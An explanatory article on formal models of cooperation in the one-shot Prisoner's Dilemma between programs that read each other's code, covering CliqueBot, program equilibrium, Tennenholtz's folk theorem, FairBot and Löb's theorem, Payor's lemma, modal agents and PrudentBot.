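# Formal and toy models of cooperation between agents who only model each other

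## The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and programs that read each other

Two agents who cannot talk, sign a contract or punish each other may still cooperate if each can work out what the other will do. Since the 1980s, economists, computer scientists and logicians have built mathematical models of this possibility. In many of them, the agents are computer programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, game theory's standard example of two players who each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had both cooperated. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the puzzle at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later supplied the name and the story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

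### The game

Each player chooses once whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) uses the standard payoffs. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating in this table is like giving a gift. Starting from mutual defection, where each player has 1, a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 2. If only Row cooperates, Row drops to 0 and Column rises to 3. If both cooperate, each loses 1, gains 2, and finishes with 2.

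The strongest argument for defecting is dominance, meaning that each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The same holds for Column. Howard adds that a defector is sure of at least 1 while a cooperator may get nothing, and that mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only their own.

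Mutual defection is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-optimal. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when any change that helps one player hurts another, and moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises both players' payoffs from 1 to 2. If the players met repeatedly with no known last round, they could sustain cooperation by rewarding and punishing each other, but a one-shot game has no later rounds in which to do this.

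Anatol Rapoport argued for cooperating anyway in 1966. If both players are fully rational, know this of each other, and face the same situation, Column will reach the same conclusion as Row, just as two good students who work the same sum get the same answer. Each player then gets 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, so Row should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". One objection is that Row's choice does not cause Column's, and with Column's choice held fixed, Row still gets 1 more by defecting. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) accept that the claim is controversial among decision theorists and start from a stronger assumption, that each agent has some ability to predict what the other will do.

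### Acausal trade and the regress of prediction

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot affect or contact each other, where each acts on its prediction of what the other does. The discussion forum LessWrong describes agents who are too far apart for light to pass between them, or who live at different times, and who have no reputation to protect and no court to enforce anything. They need not resemble each other or want the same things, and each may have to estimate how likely it is that the other exists. In one of the forum's examples, one agent values time and another values space. An agent in a universe rich in the resource it has little use for can do little for itself but a lot for the other. If each would help the other in that position, both gain on average. This has the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each agent loses something by helping, gains more than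 that if the other helps, and cannot cause the other to help by helping first.

Howard studied the dilemma through programs because arguments like Rapoport's quickly run into "the murky waters of free will, determinism and backwards causation". These questions don't arise when the players are programs, and there is no need to define a rational player or assume that a best choice exists. Instead of assuming that each player knows the other is rational, the model assumes that each program has the other's code, and a prediction is either right or wrong about what that code outputs. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, add that real agents usually know something about each other before they meet, and that full access to the other's code is the limiting case of such knowledge. Full access is a generous assumption for acausal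 traders, who exchange nothing, including code.

A program that can read its opponent's code may still be unable to predict what the opponent will do. The natural approach is to simulate the opponent with the program's own code as input, then decide. But if programs A and B both do this, A's simulation of B contains a simulation of A, which contains a simulation of B, and so on, so neither program ever returns an answer.

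A time limit helps only if one side is faster. Howard imagines a "superior" program that has enough time to compute any "inferior" program's move, and copies it. An inferior program written with this in mind does best to cooperate, since it gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. But any program that simulates its opponents for N steps cannot predict the moves of some program that takes longer to halt.

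Unlimited speed would not cure everything either, because the players' plans may fail to settle what happens. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, consider two players who each commit to matching the other's action. Both cooperating is consistent with that, and so is both defecting. If one player commits to match and the other to mismatch, no outcome is consistent. (Their everyday version has two shops, each advertising a price of $500 and a promise to undercut any competitor by $50.)

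Researchers have dealt with the regress in three ways. First, a program can search for a proof that its opponent cooperates, without running the opponent. Barasz and colleagues call such a program FairBot. Second, it can use grounded simulation, in which it cooperates without looking with some small probability and otherwise runs the opponent and copies the result, so that the chain of simulations eventually stops. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) compares this to tit for tat, the repeated-game strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. Third, a program can assign probabilities to what its opponent will do and act on those.

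The oldest cooperative program in this literature avoids the regress more cheaply. It doesn't predict anything.

### Program games and CliqueBot

In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) represented players as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and suggested that they might exchange Gödel numbers before play. A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes a text, here a machine's complete description. Howard credits Binmore with the idea of studying players who have these numbers written on their foreheads. Binmore wanted rational players to be able to exploit opponents who play badly, and he still regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

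The modern form of the idea is the program game, which can be built from any ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code as input and outputs an action. The players then get the payoffs the original game assigns to that pair of actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, meaning that neither player gains by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. The definition makes sense only if the programs return an answer, so theorists either restrict the programming language or treat a program that never halts as if it had defected, which *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) allows. The setting was only theoretical for most of its history, but *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) has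 language models write the programs.

Howard's program, MIRROR, cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues renamed it CliqueBot, which is the name still in use.

If both players submit CliqueBot, each program finds that the two texts match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. If Row submits anything else, the texts no longer match and Column's CliqueBot defects. Row then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both payoffs are less than 2, so Row has no reason to switch. The same holds for Column, so two CliqueBots are in program equilibrium.

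The dominance argument does not carry over to the program game, because it compares Row's options with Column's action held fixed. In the program game, the equilibrium test holds Column's *program* fixed, and the action that program returns can depend on the source code Row submits. This makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, since neither player can change the other's action by switching programs.

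CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and they cooperate back. Howard calculates the scores for an imaginary tournament in which five CliqueBots and five programs that always defect each play every other entrant once. A defector gets 1 from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A CliqueBot gets 1 from each of the five defectors and 2 from each of its four copies, for a total of 13. A lone CliqueBot among defectors would score the same as they do, 1 a game, but two CliqueBots would each outscore the defectors. A single defector entering a population of CliqueBots would score less than they do from the start.

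### How a program can contain its own text

CliqueBot has to compare its opponent's text with its own, and it is not obvious that a program can do this. If the program stores a full copy of itself, the copy makes the program longer, so the copy has to be longer too, and it seems that no finite program could contain one.

The solution is to store half of the text and use it twice, so the text doesn't have to contain a complete copy of itself. Howard first explains this in English. If A is the instructions, the complete text is A followed by A in quotation marks. The instructions tell the reader to take the quoted passage, check that the opponent's text begins with it, and then check that the rest of the opponent's text is the same passage in quotation marks. Any text that passes both checks is identical, character for character, to the reader's own.

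The same paper has a version in BASIC, a simple programming language, with eighteen working lines, the same eighteen lines stored as data, and a line marking the end. The program goes through its data twice, comparing the stored lines first with the opponent's working lines and then with the opponent's data lines. Programmers call a program that reproduces its own text a quine, and Kleene's recursion theorem, a 1938 result in the theory of computation, guarantees that this kind of self-reference is always possible. Many later papers instead give each program its own source code as an extra input, which Oesterheld notes doesn't change any of the results.

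CliqueBot had more than one inventor. Just before the 1988 paper went to press, Howard discovered that R. P. McAfee of the University of Western Ontario had the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. LaVictoire and colleagues note that McAfee's version was a formula in recursion theory. Ariel Rubinstein described the program again in a 1998 book. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz arrived at it through internet commerce, where software agents were starting to bid on behalf of their owners, and traced it to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz also gave program equilibrium its name and asked more broadly which outcomes, of which games, such programs can sustain.

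### The folk theorems

According to the "folk theorem" for ordinary repeated games, almost any outcome can be stable if the players can later punish whoever departs from it. Tennenholtz showed that programs that read each other can also make such outcomes stable in a game played only once.

Tennenholtz's theorem is that program equilibria can achieve exactly the payoffs that are *feasible* and *individually rational*. A set of payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if some combination of strategies produces it, where each player may randomise independently. It is individually rational if it gives every player at least their *threat point*, the lowest payoff the other players can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat point is 1, because the opponent can defect and the best response then earns 1.

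The proof generalises CliqueBot to a single program that contains each player's part in the target outcome and a table listing, for each player, what the others must do to hold that player to their threat point. The program compares its own text with every other submission. It plays its owner's part in the target outcome if all the texts match, and its owner's part in punishing player *i* if player *i*'s text differs. When everyone submits this program, they get the target outcome. A player who alone submits something else gets at most their threat point, which is no better for them than the target outcome. Tennenholtz used a language without loops so that every program halts.

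The theorem also allows unequal deals. Suppose Row always cooperates and Column cooperates with probability 3/4. Row always gives up 1 and receives 2 with probability 3/4, for an expected payoff of 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5. Column gives up 1 with probability 3/4 and always receives 2, for an expected payoff of 1 − 0.75 + 2 = 2.25. Both payoffs are above the 1 that each player gets from mutual defection, so a suitable program makes this outcome an equilibrium. There are infinitely many other unequal equilibria like it.

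Kalai and colleagues extended the result by letting the players coordinate their randomness. Their players choose "commitment devices", which might be programs, contracts or lawyers with known habits. Each device responds to the other player's device, not to the action that device produces. This avoids the regress. For example, a shop's advertisement must name a definite price for every advertisement the competitor might print. Players can also choose not to commit.

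One of their examples shows what coordination adds. Two players can each fight or relinquish. If both fight they get 2 each, if both relinquish they get nothing, and if only one fights that player gets 10 and the other 0. Tossing a coin to decide who fights is fair and efficient, and gives each player 5 on average. Players who randomise independently cannot reproduce this, since sometimes both will fight and sometimes neither will. Their best symmetric plan is for each to fight with probability 5/8, which yields only 3⅛ each on average. Kalai and colleagues give the same payoffs, 3⅛ under Tennenholtz's theorem and 5 under their own, for a slightly more elaborate version of the game.

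The players can randomize jointly without a shared coin. Each player's device contains a joint plan, such as "half the time Row fights, half the time Column does", a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans match, the devices add the two numbers and drop the whole part. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 sum to 1.3, which leaves 0.3, and a result below one half could mean that Row fights. As long as one player picks a number uniformly at random, the result is uniformly random whatever the other picks, so neither can rig the draw. If the plans differ, both devices play their fallbacks, which each player has chosen to hold the other to the threat point. This lets two players reach every individually rational payoff, including those that need correlated actions.

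In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, this extra power makes no difference. The effects of giving and receiving add up, so players who randomise independently can already reach every average payoff that a shared coin would allow. The larger difficulty in this game is the number of equilibria. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria need a high degree of coordination, and they find it hard to imagine that two parties who cannot communicate would sign the same contract out of the many available. They expect a little conversation beforehand to solve the problem, but acausal traders cannot talk to each other.

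### One added comment

The difficulty is already acute for CliqueBot, even when the players agree on what the outcome should be. Suppose Row submits CliqueBot and Column submits CliqueBot with an added comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. The two programs follow the same rule, but their texts differ, so both defect and each player gets 1. Either player could have got 2 by submitting the other's version, but if both had done so, their texts would still have differed. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria "extremely fragile". Tennenholtz's folk theorem has the same weakness because its proof depends on the same comparison of texts.

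Howard noted from the start that a few extra spaces are enough to split a population into types that cooperate among themselves and defect on everyone else. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. This also answers the complaint that two identical programs are really one player, because programs that share a subroutine can differ in everything else. But a stray space inside the subroutine would still prevent cooperation. Nakayama proposed a "kinship-recognizing" program, which cooperates with a wider class of similar programs as well as with exact copies.

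A programmer could also give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents. LaVictoire and colleagues object that for any two programs to cooperate, their programmers would have to anticipate each other explicitly, and all the reasoning about which programs to trust would happen before the programs ran. CliqueBot would defect against a cooperative program that nobody had thought to list. Oesterheld checked CliqueBot, there called "Cooperate with Copies", against four later programs designed to cooperate more robustly by proof or by simulation. With suitable settings, those four all cooperate with one another, but CliqueBot defects against all four, and they defect against it.

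## Cooperation by proof: FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot judges its opponent by its behaviour, not by the text of its code, so adding a comment to that code makes no difference. It searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent cooperates. A proof is a finite text that a computer can check line by line, without running the opponent.

### Turning programs and proofs into numbers

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, covering counting, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. It can also express claims about programs, because Gödel numbering turns texts into numbers, and a program's run is a series of texts, each of which follows from the one before by a fixed rule. "Program X cooperates when it receives the source code of Y" therefore becomes a very long statement about whole numbers, which PA may be able to prove.

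Proofs are also texts, so whole numbers can encode them. For any statement φ, "there is a PA proof of φ" means that some whole number encodes a valid proof whose last line is φ. Logicians write this as □φ and read the box as "it is provable that". In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) distinguishes □φ, a sentence that can appear as a line in a PA proof, from the remark that PA proves φ, which a person makes from outside the system.

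Three rules govern the box. The arrow in "φ → ψ" means "if φ, then ψ".

- Necessitation: if PA proves φ, then PA also proves □φ. The proof of φ is a particular number, and PA can confirm by calculation that this number encodes a valid proof.
- Distributivity: □(φ → ψ) and □φ together imply □ψ, because joining the two proofs gives a proof of ψ.
- Internal necessitation: □φ → □□φ. This is necessitation again, but as a statement that PA itself proves.

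PA cannot prove every implication of the form □φ → φ, or "if φ is provable, then φ is true", so this is not a fourth rule. Mathematicians generally believe that PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. If it is, then all of these implications are true, including those PA cannot prove. Löb's theorem shows which ones it can prove.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

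The assumption looks much weaker than the conclusion. Anyone who thinks PA is sound will agree that if PA proves some open conjecture in number theory, the conjecture is true. They can agree to this without knowing whether the conjecture is true. Yet if PA could prove that implication, it could also prove the conjecture. So PA proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ. When φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, □φ → φ amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. Löb's theorem then becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction.

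The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. The trick that lets a program contain its own text also lets a logician build a sentence Ψ that PA proves equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then φ", or □Ψ → φ. Now suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA proves each of these lines:

1. Ψ → (□Ψ → φ), from the way Ψ was built.
2. □Ψ → □(□Ψ → φ), by necessitation and distributivity from line 1.
3. □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □φ), by distributivity from line 2.
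4. □Ψ → □□Ψ, by internal necessitation.
5. □Ψ → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □Ψ → φ, from line 5 and the assumption that □φ → φ.
7. Ψ, because line 6 is exactly what Ψ is equivalent to.
8. □Ψ, by necessitation from line 7.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

Logicians have usually read the theorem as a limit on how far a system can endorse its own proofs. It also provides a way to make a statement φ true, which is to arrange for "if φ is provable, then φ" to hold and for PA to prove that it holds.

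### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. It needs its own source code to express that claim, and it gets the code the same way CliqueBot does.

If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, FairBot is unexploitable, because it cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. Against opponents that always halt, it is enough for PA to be consistent. If such an opponent defects, its whole run can be written out as a proof in PA that it defects, and a consistent PA cannot also prove that it cooperates.

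FairBot's definition sets no limit on proof length, so a real program that followed it might search forever. Barasz and colleagues treat FairBot as a formula of arithmetic rather than software to run, and note that versions with a high enough limit behave the same way.

FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because there is no proof of cooperation to find, and it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. The result against a second FairBot is harder to predict, since each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report putting this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty in total, using DupocBot, which is FairBot with a limit on proof length. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the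 search would reach its limit without finding a proof and the program would defect against its copy.

In fact two FairBots cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different styles. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. PA proves the following:

1. □A → B and □B → A. This is just the definition of the two programs: each cooperates if the other provably cooperates.
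2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
3. □(A and B) → (A and B). By line 2, a proof of both gives a proof of A and a proof of B, and by line 1 these make B and A true.
4. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

Since PA proves A, the second FairBot has the proof it needs and cooperates. Since PA proves B, so does the first.

If the two texts are identical, A and B are the same statement, and line 1 alone is enough to apply Löb's theorem. Barasz and colleagues call this a "tidy logical accident" and give the longer argument to show that cooperation does not depend on identical texts. The proof depends only on what the programs do, so a stray space or a different programming language makes no difference. Under certain conditions, the programs can even use different proof systems.

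Löb's argument uses a sentence Ψ, which in this case is roughly, as Critch and colleagues put it, "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate". The proof that Ψ is true takes only a few lines. Most of the audience went wrong by expecting an endless proof, in which the first program proves that the second proves that the first proves, and so on, but Löb's argument doesn't need that chain.

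Two FairBots are also in program equilibrium. Suppose Row submits a different program. If Column's FairBot defects, Row gets at most 1. If FairBot cooperates, Row's new program must also cooperate, so Row gets 2, the same as before. Duclaux and colleagues make this argument for DupocBot and have formalised the theory of such length-limited programs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

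Barasz and colleagues credit the first proof to Vladimir Slepnev, who posted *AI cooperation in practice* on LessWrong in 2010 under the name cousin_it. Until then, the case for this kind of cooperation had rested on the players being alike. Slepnev asked in the post whether it would also work for very different programs, such as "a human-created AI versus an extraterrestrial crystalloid AI". Each of his programs looked for a proof that both would choose the same action and cooperated if it found one, so they were not quite FairBots.

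A commenter recalled an objection to the plain rule "cooperate if and only if our actions match". Neither choice obeys this rule against a program that always defects, because cooperating makes the actions differ and defecting makes them match. A program that searches for a proof avoids the problem. It defects because it finds no proof, even though the actions then match. Cousin it's argument, posted on the forum's wiki under the same title, follows Löb's proof in twelve steps, with limits on the lengths of the proofs.

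### Why the two FairBots don't both defect

Mutual defection looks just as consistent. If both programs defect, it seems that neither can find a proof that the other cooperates, so each is right to defect.

The argument that proves cooperation fails at its first step for defection, because FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. That step would require PA to prove that if the first FairBot provably defects, then the second defects. The second defects only if there is *no* proof that the first cooperates. A proof that the first defects rules out a proof that it cooperates only if PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove that it is. In the LessWrong post that announced the paper by Barasz and colleagues, co-author Patrick LaVictoire calls this "a subtle but essential feature of mathematical logic".

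Slepnev's wiki page has a one-program example of the same effect. The program looks for a proof that it returns 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. Otherwise it does the same for 2 and then for 3, and it returns 0 if every search fails. The program returns 1 because PA proves "if this program provably returns 1, then it returns 1", which is the premise of Löb's theorem. The matching statement for 2 is not provable, because the program tries 1 first.

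Critch and colleagues reverse DupocBot's rule to get a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Duclaux and colleagues call it CupodBot. It never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it, but when the limit on proof length is high enough, two CupodBots defect against each other, by the same argument with the actions swapped. Critch and colleagues warn that two companies or other institutions that have cooperated only because neither understood the other well may start to defect once they open their inner workings to each other. They recommend that such institutions adopt DupocBot's default first.

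### Payor's lemma

Löb's proof depends on Ψ, which is hard to connect with anything the players do. Critch and colleagues conceded that the explanation may be "somewhat intuitively unsatisfying" and conjectured that a more illuminating one exists. James Payor later found a way to prove cooperation without Ψ. Payor's lemma is that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates". The group is "trustworthy" if □x → x holds, meaning that the group cooperates if it verifies that it will. The lemma assumes that the group will cooperate if it can verify that it is trustworthy.

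| Line | Reason | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. x → (□x → x) | A true statement follows from any assumption | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy |
| 2. □x → □(□x → x) | Necessitation and distributivity, from line 1 | If it verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy |
| 3. □(□x → x) → x | Assumption | If it is verifiably trustworthy, it cooperates |
| 4. □x → x | Lines 2 and 3 | The group is trustworthy |
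| 5. □(□x → x) | Necessitation, from line 4 | It is verifiably trustworthy |
| 6. x | Lines 3 and 5 | The group cooperates |

Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) applies Payor's lemma to three agents, and the same argument works for more. Let E be the statement that all three cooperate. Each agent may use its own proof system, as long as it contains PA, and □E now means that E is provable in all three systems. Each agent cooperates if it can prove □E → E, which says "if all of us can prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone does". If all three can prove this, then all three cooperate. So □(□E → E) → E holds, and the lemma gives E.

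□E → E is automatically true if E has no proof, so under this rule an agent that could prove that E has no proof would cooperate for a bad reason. Löb's theorem rules this out if all the agents use PA. If PA could prove that E is unprovable, it could also prove □E → E, then E by Löb's theorem, and so a contradiction.

Löb's theorem also protects members from exploitation if they use PA and cooperate only when they can prove □E → E. When one of them cooperates, PA proves □E → E, so by Löb's theorem it proves E, and if PA is sound, everyone cooperates. In a comment on Critch's post, Payor proved that a two-player version is also unexploitable. This program cooperates when it can prove that its own provable cooperation would imply the opponent's. Payor added that it cooperates exactly when the opponent provably cooperates, which is FairBot's rule.

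### What each route assumes

The proof of Löb's theorem needs all three rules for the box and the self-referring sentence Ψ. The proof of Payor's lemma needs only necessitation and distributivity, as Kumar (2023) points out in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, so the lemma also holds in much weaker logics. The agents still have to refer to their own code, because E includes each agent's own action.

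Critch describes the new proof of group cooperation as roughly three times shorter, with about 6 lines of logic instead of about 18. The longer count includes a proof of Löb's theorem. Given that theorem, the four lines above prove that two FairBots cooperate, and they extend easily to three programs that each look for a proof that the other two cooperate. The new proof saves lines for someone starting without Löb's theorem, but it doesn't lead any new pair of programs to cooperate.

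Demski (2025) explains in *Comparing Payor & Löb* why the two routes are so similar. Demski calls □x "belief" and □(□x → x) "trust". Belief implies trust, by line 2 of Payor's proof, and trust implies belief, by Löb's theorem. So when □ means provability, an agent that waits for trust acts under the same conditions as one that waits for belief. Trust and belief are not equivalent when agents reason with probabilities, since a person can be confident that their beliefs about x are accurate while thinking x itself unlikely. Much of the interest in Payor's lemma comes from its probabilistic form.

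*Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (Payor, 2023) describes five related designs, then uses the same method to prove Löb's theorem. Payor had hoped the designs would be more distinct from Löb's theorem, but concedes that they may be more like it than expected. In a later note, Payor again holds that the new designs have better foundations, but doesn't fully explain why. In the simplest design for groups, a single process does the checking for everyone. It activates if it can prove that its provable activation would make everyone cooperate, and each member cooperates if the process provably activates. Payor warns that this design is open to manipulation if the process does its checking badly.

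### Cooperating with a program that always cooperates

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that cooperates whatever its opponent does. This gives FairBot a payoff of 2, when it could have got 3 by defecting, at no risk. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault and designed another program, PrudentBot, to correct it.

They first consider the reply that FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot is a virtue, because it repays even those who trust it blindly. They answer that this treats programs too much like people, and give a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold would rather stay at home than infect anyone. The virus has a "choice" too, since it could mutate and put the person in hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak, but cold viruses are very unlikely to do this. Formally, the person and the virus are in a Prisoner's Dilemma,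 and the virus is a CooperateBot. Nobody would conclude that the person ought to go out and infect their friends to repay the virus for its restraint.

The world has no built-in division between agents and everything else. Anything that doesn't predict what a player will do, from a virus to a rock that happens not to fall on someone, can be described as a CooperateBot in a suitable game. A player who cooperated with all of them would constantly make sacrifices and gain nothing. Likewise, in acausal trade, a player has no reason to help a distant agent in return for help that the agent would have given anyway.

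Barasz and colleagues allow two exceptions. It might make sense to negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly. If a player cares about the other party's welfare for its own sake, the payoffs should already include this, and the game may no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Much of the intuition that it is wrong to exploit a trusting partner probably comes from this second case, but that intuition doesn't help FairBot in the game as defined, where a payoff of 3 is better than 2.

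A better defence of FairBot is that exploiting others takes more complicated code. One commenter on the announcement pointed out that a complicated program is harder for its opponents to trust, and an opponent with a limited search may fail to find the proof it needs. Exploitation is also risky when a player is unsure which program it faces. Suppose the player thinks the opponent is CooperateBot with probability p, and otherwise a program that cooperates only if the player does. Cooperating earns 2 either way. Defecting earns 3 with probability p and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 2p on average, so defecting is better only if p is more than one half.

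## Modal agents: how outcomes are computed and why no agent is best

PrudentBot corrects FairBot's fault with a second check. It cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, the program that always defects. CooperateBot fails this check, so PrudentBot can safely defect against it. It is less obvious what PrudentBot does against FairBot or a copy of itself, and writing a new proof for every pair of programs would be slow. Barasz and colleagues therefore defined a class of programs, the modal agents, whose matches anyone can work out with a small table.

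### Modal agents and their rank

A modal agent's action depends only on whether certain statements about its opponent's behaviour are provable. The statements can be about what the opponent does against the agent itself, or against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. Write X(Z) = C for "X cooperates with Z". Then X is a modal agent if there are simpler modal agents Y₁ to Yₙ and a formula φ such that PA proves, for every opponent Z:

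X(Z) = C ↔ φ( Z(X) = C, Z(Y₁) = C, …, Z(Yₙ) = C )

The double arrow means "exactly when". Every statement about Z in φ must be inside a box, so φ depends only on whether that statement is provable. For FairBot, φ is □[Z(FairBot) = C].

An agent has rank 0 if its formula mentions only the opponent's behaviour towards the agent itself. A rank-1 agent's formula can also mention the opponent's behaviour towards rank-0 agents, and so on. This prevents two agents from being defined in terms of each other. FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot have rank 0, and PrudentBot has rank 1 because its formula mentions DefectBot.

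A modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA proves that they behave alike against everyone. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it cooperates with an exact copy of itself but not with a copy that has an added comment.

The boxes guarantee an outcome. Without them, two players who match each other give the equation "p exactly when p", which has two solutions, and a matcher facing a mismatcher gives "p exactly when not p", which has none. When p appears only inside boxes on the right-hand side, the fixed-point theorem of provability logic, the logic of the box, ensures that a solution exists and that any two solutions are provably equivalent. Substituting one modal agent's formula into the other's gives an equation of this kind for their match, so the two formulas alone determine what both agents do. *A primer on provability logic* notes that a computer program can find the solution.

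### Working out a match

Formulas are evaluated at worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. □P holds at a world exactly when P holds at every lower-numbered world. "And", "or" and "not" work as usual within each world.

World 0 has no worlds below it, so □P holds there for every P, even a contradiction. It represents the case where PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, where PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. At world 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not, where PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. Barasz and colleagues assume that all these systems are consistent. No world in the row matches that assumption, but more of the systems are consistent at higher-numbered worlds, so the action that persists as the numbers rise is the one the agent actually takes.

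An agent's action at a world depends only on what happens at lower worlds, so the table can be filled in from left to right, with exactly one possible value for each entry. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* (Mennen 2017) shows that the actions also eventually stop changing. Once P fails at some world, □P is false at every higher world, so each box can change only once, from true to false. An agent's formula has finitely many boxes, so its action changes only finitely often.

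FairBot cooperates at a world if its opponent cooperates with it at all lower worlds. When two FairBots meet, both cooperate at world 0 because there are no lower worlds. Both then cooperate at world 1 because both cooperated at world 0, and the same reasoning applies at every higher world. The proof by Löb's theorem gives the same result.

Against DefectBot, FairBot still cooperates at world 0, but only because an inconsistent PA would prove that DefectBot cooperates. It defects at world 1 and at every later world, because DefectBot defected at world 0. So FairBot's actual move is to defect.

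The method also gives an answer for a matcher and a mismatcher. Arbital's online reference entry *Modal combat* pairs FairBot with an agent that cooperates unless FairBot provably cooperates with it. At world 0, FairBot cooperates and the other agent defects. At world 1, both defect. From world 2 on, FairBot defects and the other agent cooperates, so FairBot gets 3 and its opponent gets 0.

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that computes such matches without searching for any proofs. Questions in provability logic can be very hard to decide in the worst case, but the formulas for these agents are short, and the program was fast enough to check the examples in the paper. In 2026 A. M. Berns formalised modal agents in the proof-checking language Lean, in the ModalAgents project. Duclaux and colleagues describe it as the closest earlier work to their own, though theirs limits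 the length of proofs. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026) presents another Lean formalisation with proofs of limited length, covering nine programs.

### PrudentBot

PrudentBot cooperates if both of these hold, and otherwise defects:

1. PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

With ⊥ for a contradiction, the statement ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. PrudentBot's rule is then:

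PrudentBot(Z) = C ↔ □[Z(PrudentBot) = C] and □[¬□⊥ → Z(DefectBot) = D]

The formula ¬□⊥ is false at world 0 and true at every other world. The second check therefore passes at a given world if the opponent defects against DefectBot at every lower world except world 0.

When PrudentBot plays FairBot, PrudentBot's second check passes at every world, because FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0 but defects from world 1 onward. PrudentBot's move therefore depends only on its first check, which is the same as FairBot's rule. Both agents cooperate at every world, as they do when FairBot plays itself.

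CooperateBot always passes the first check. It passes the second at worlds 0 and 1, because that check covers only lower worlds numbered 1 or above, and there are none. It fails the second check from world 2 on, because it cooperates with DefectBot at world 1. PrudentBot therefore defects from world 2 on and gets 3, whereas FairBot would have got 2.

| First agent's action | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and later |
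|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

The table also shows how strong a system is needed to prove each result. PA proves whatever holds at every world, PA+1 whatever holds from world 1 on, and PA+2 whatever holds from world 2 on. For example, PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA cannot.

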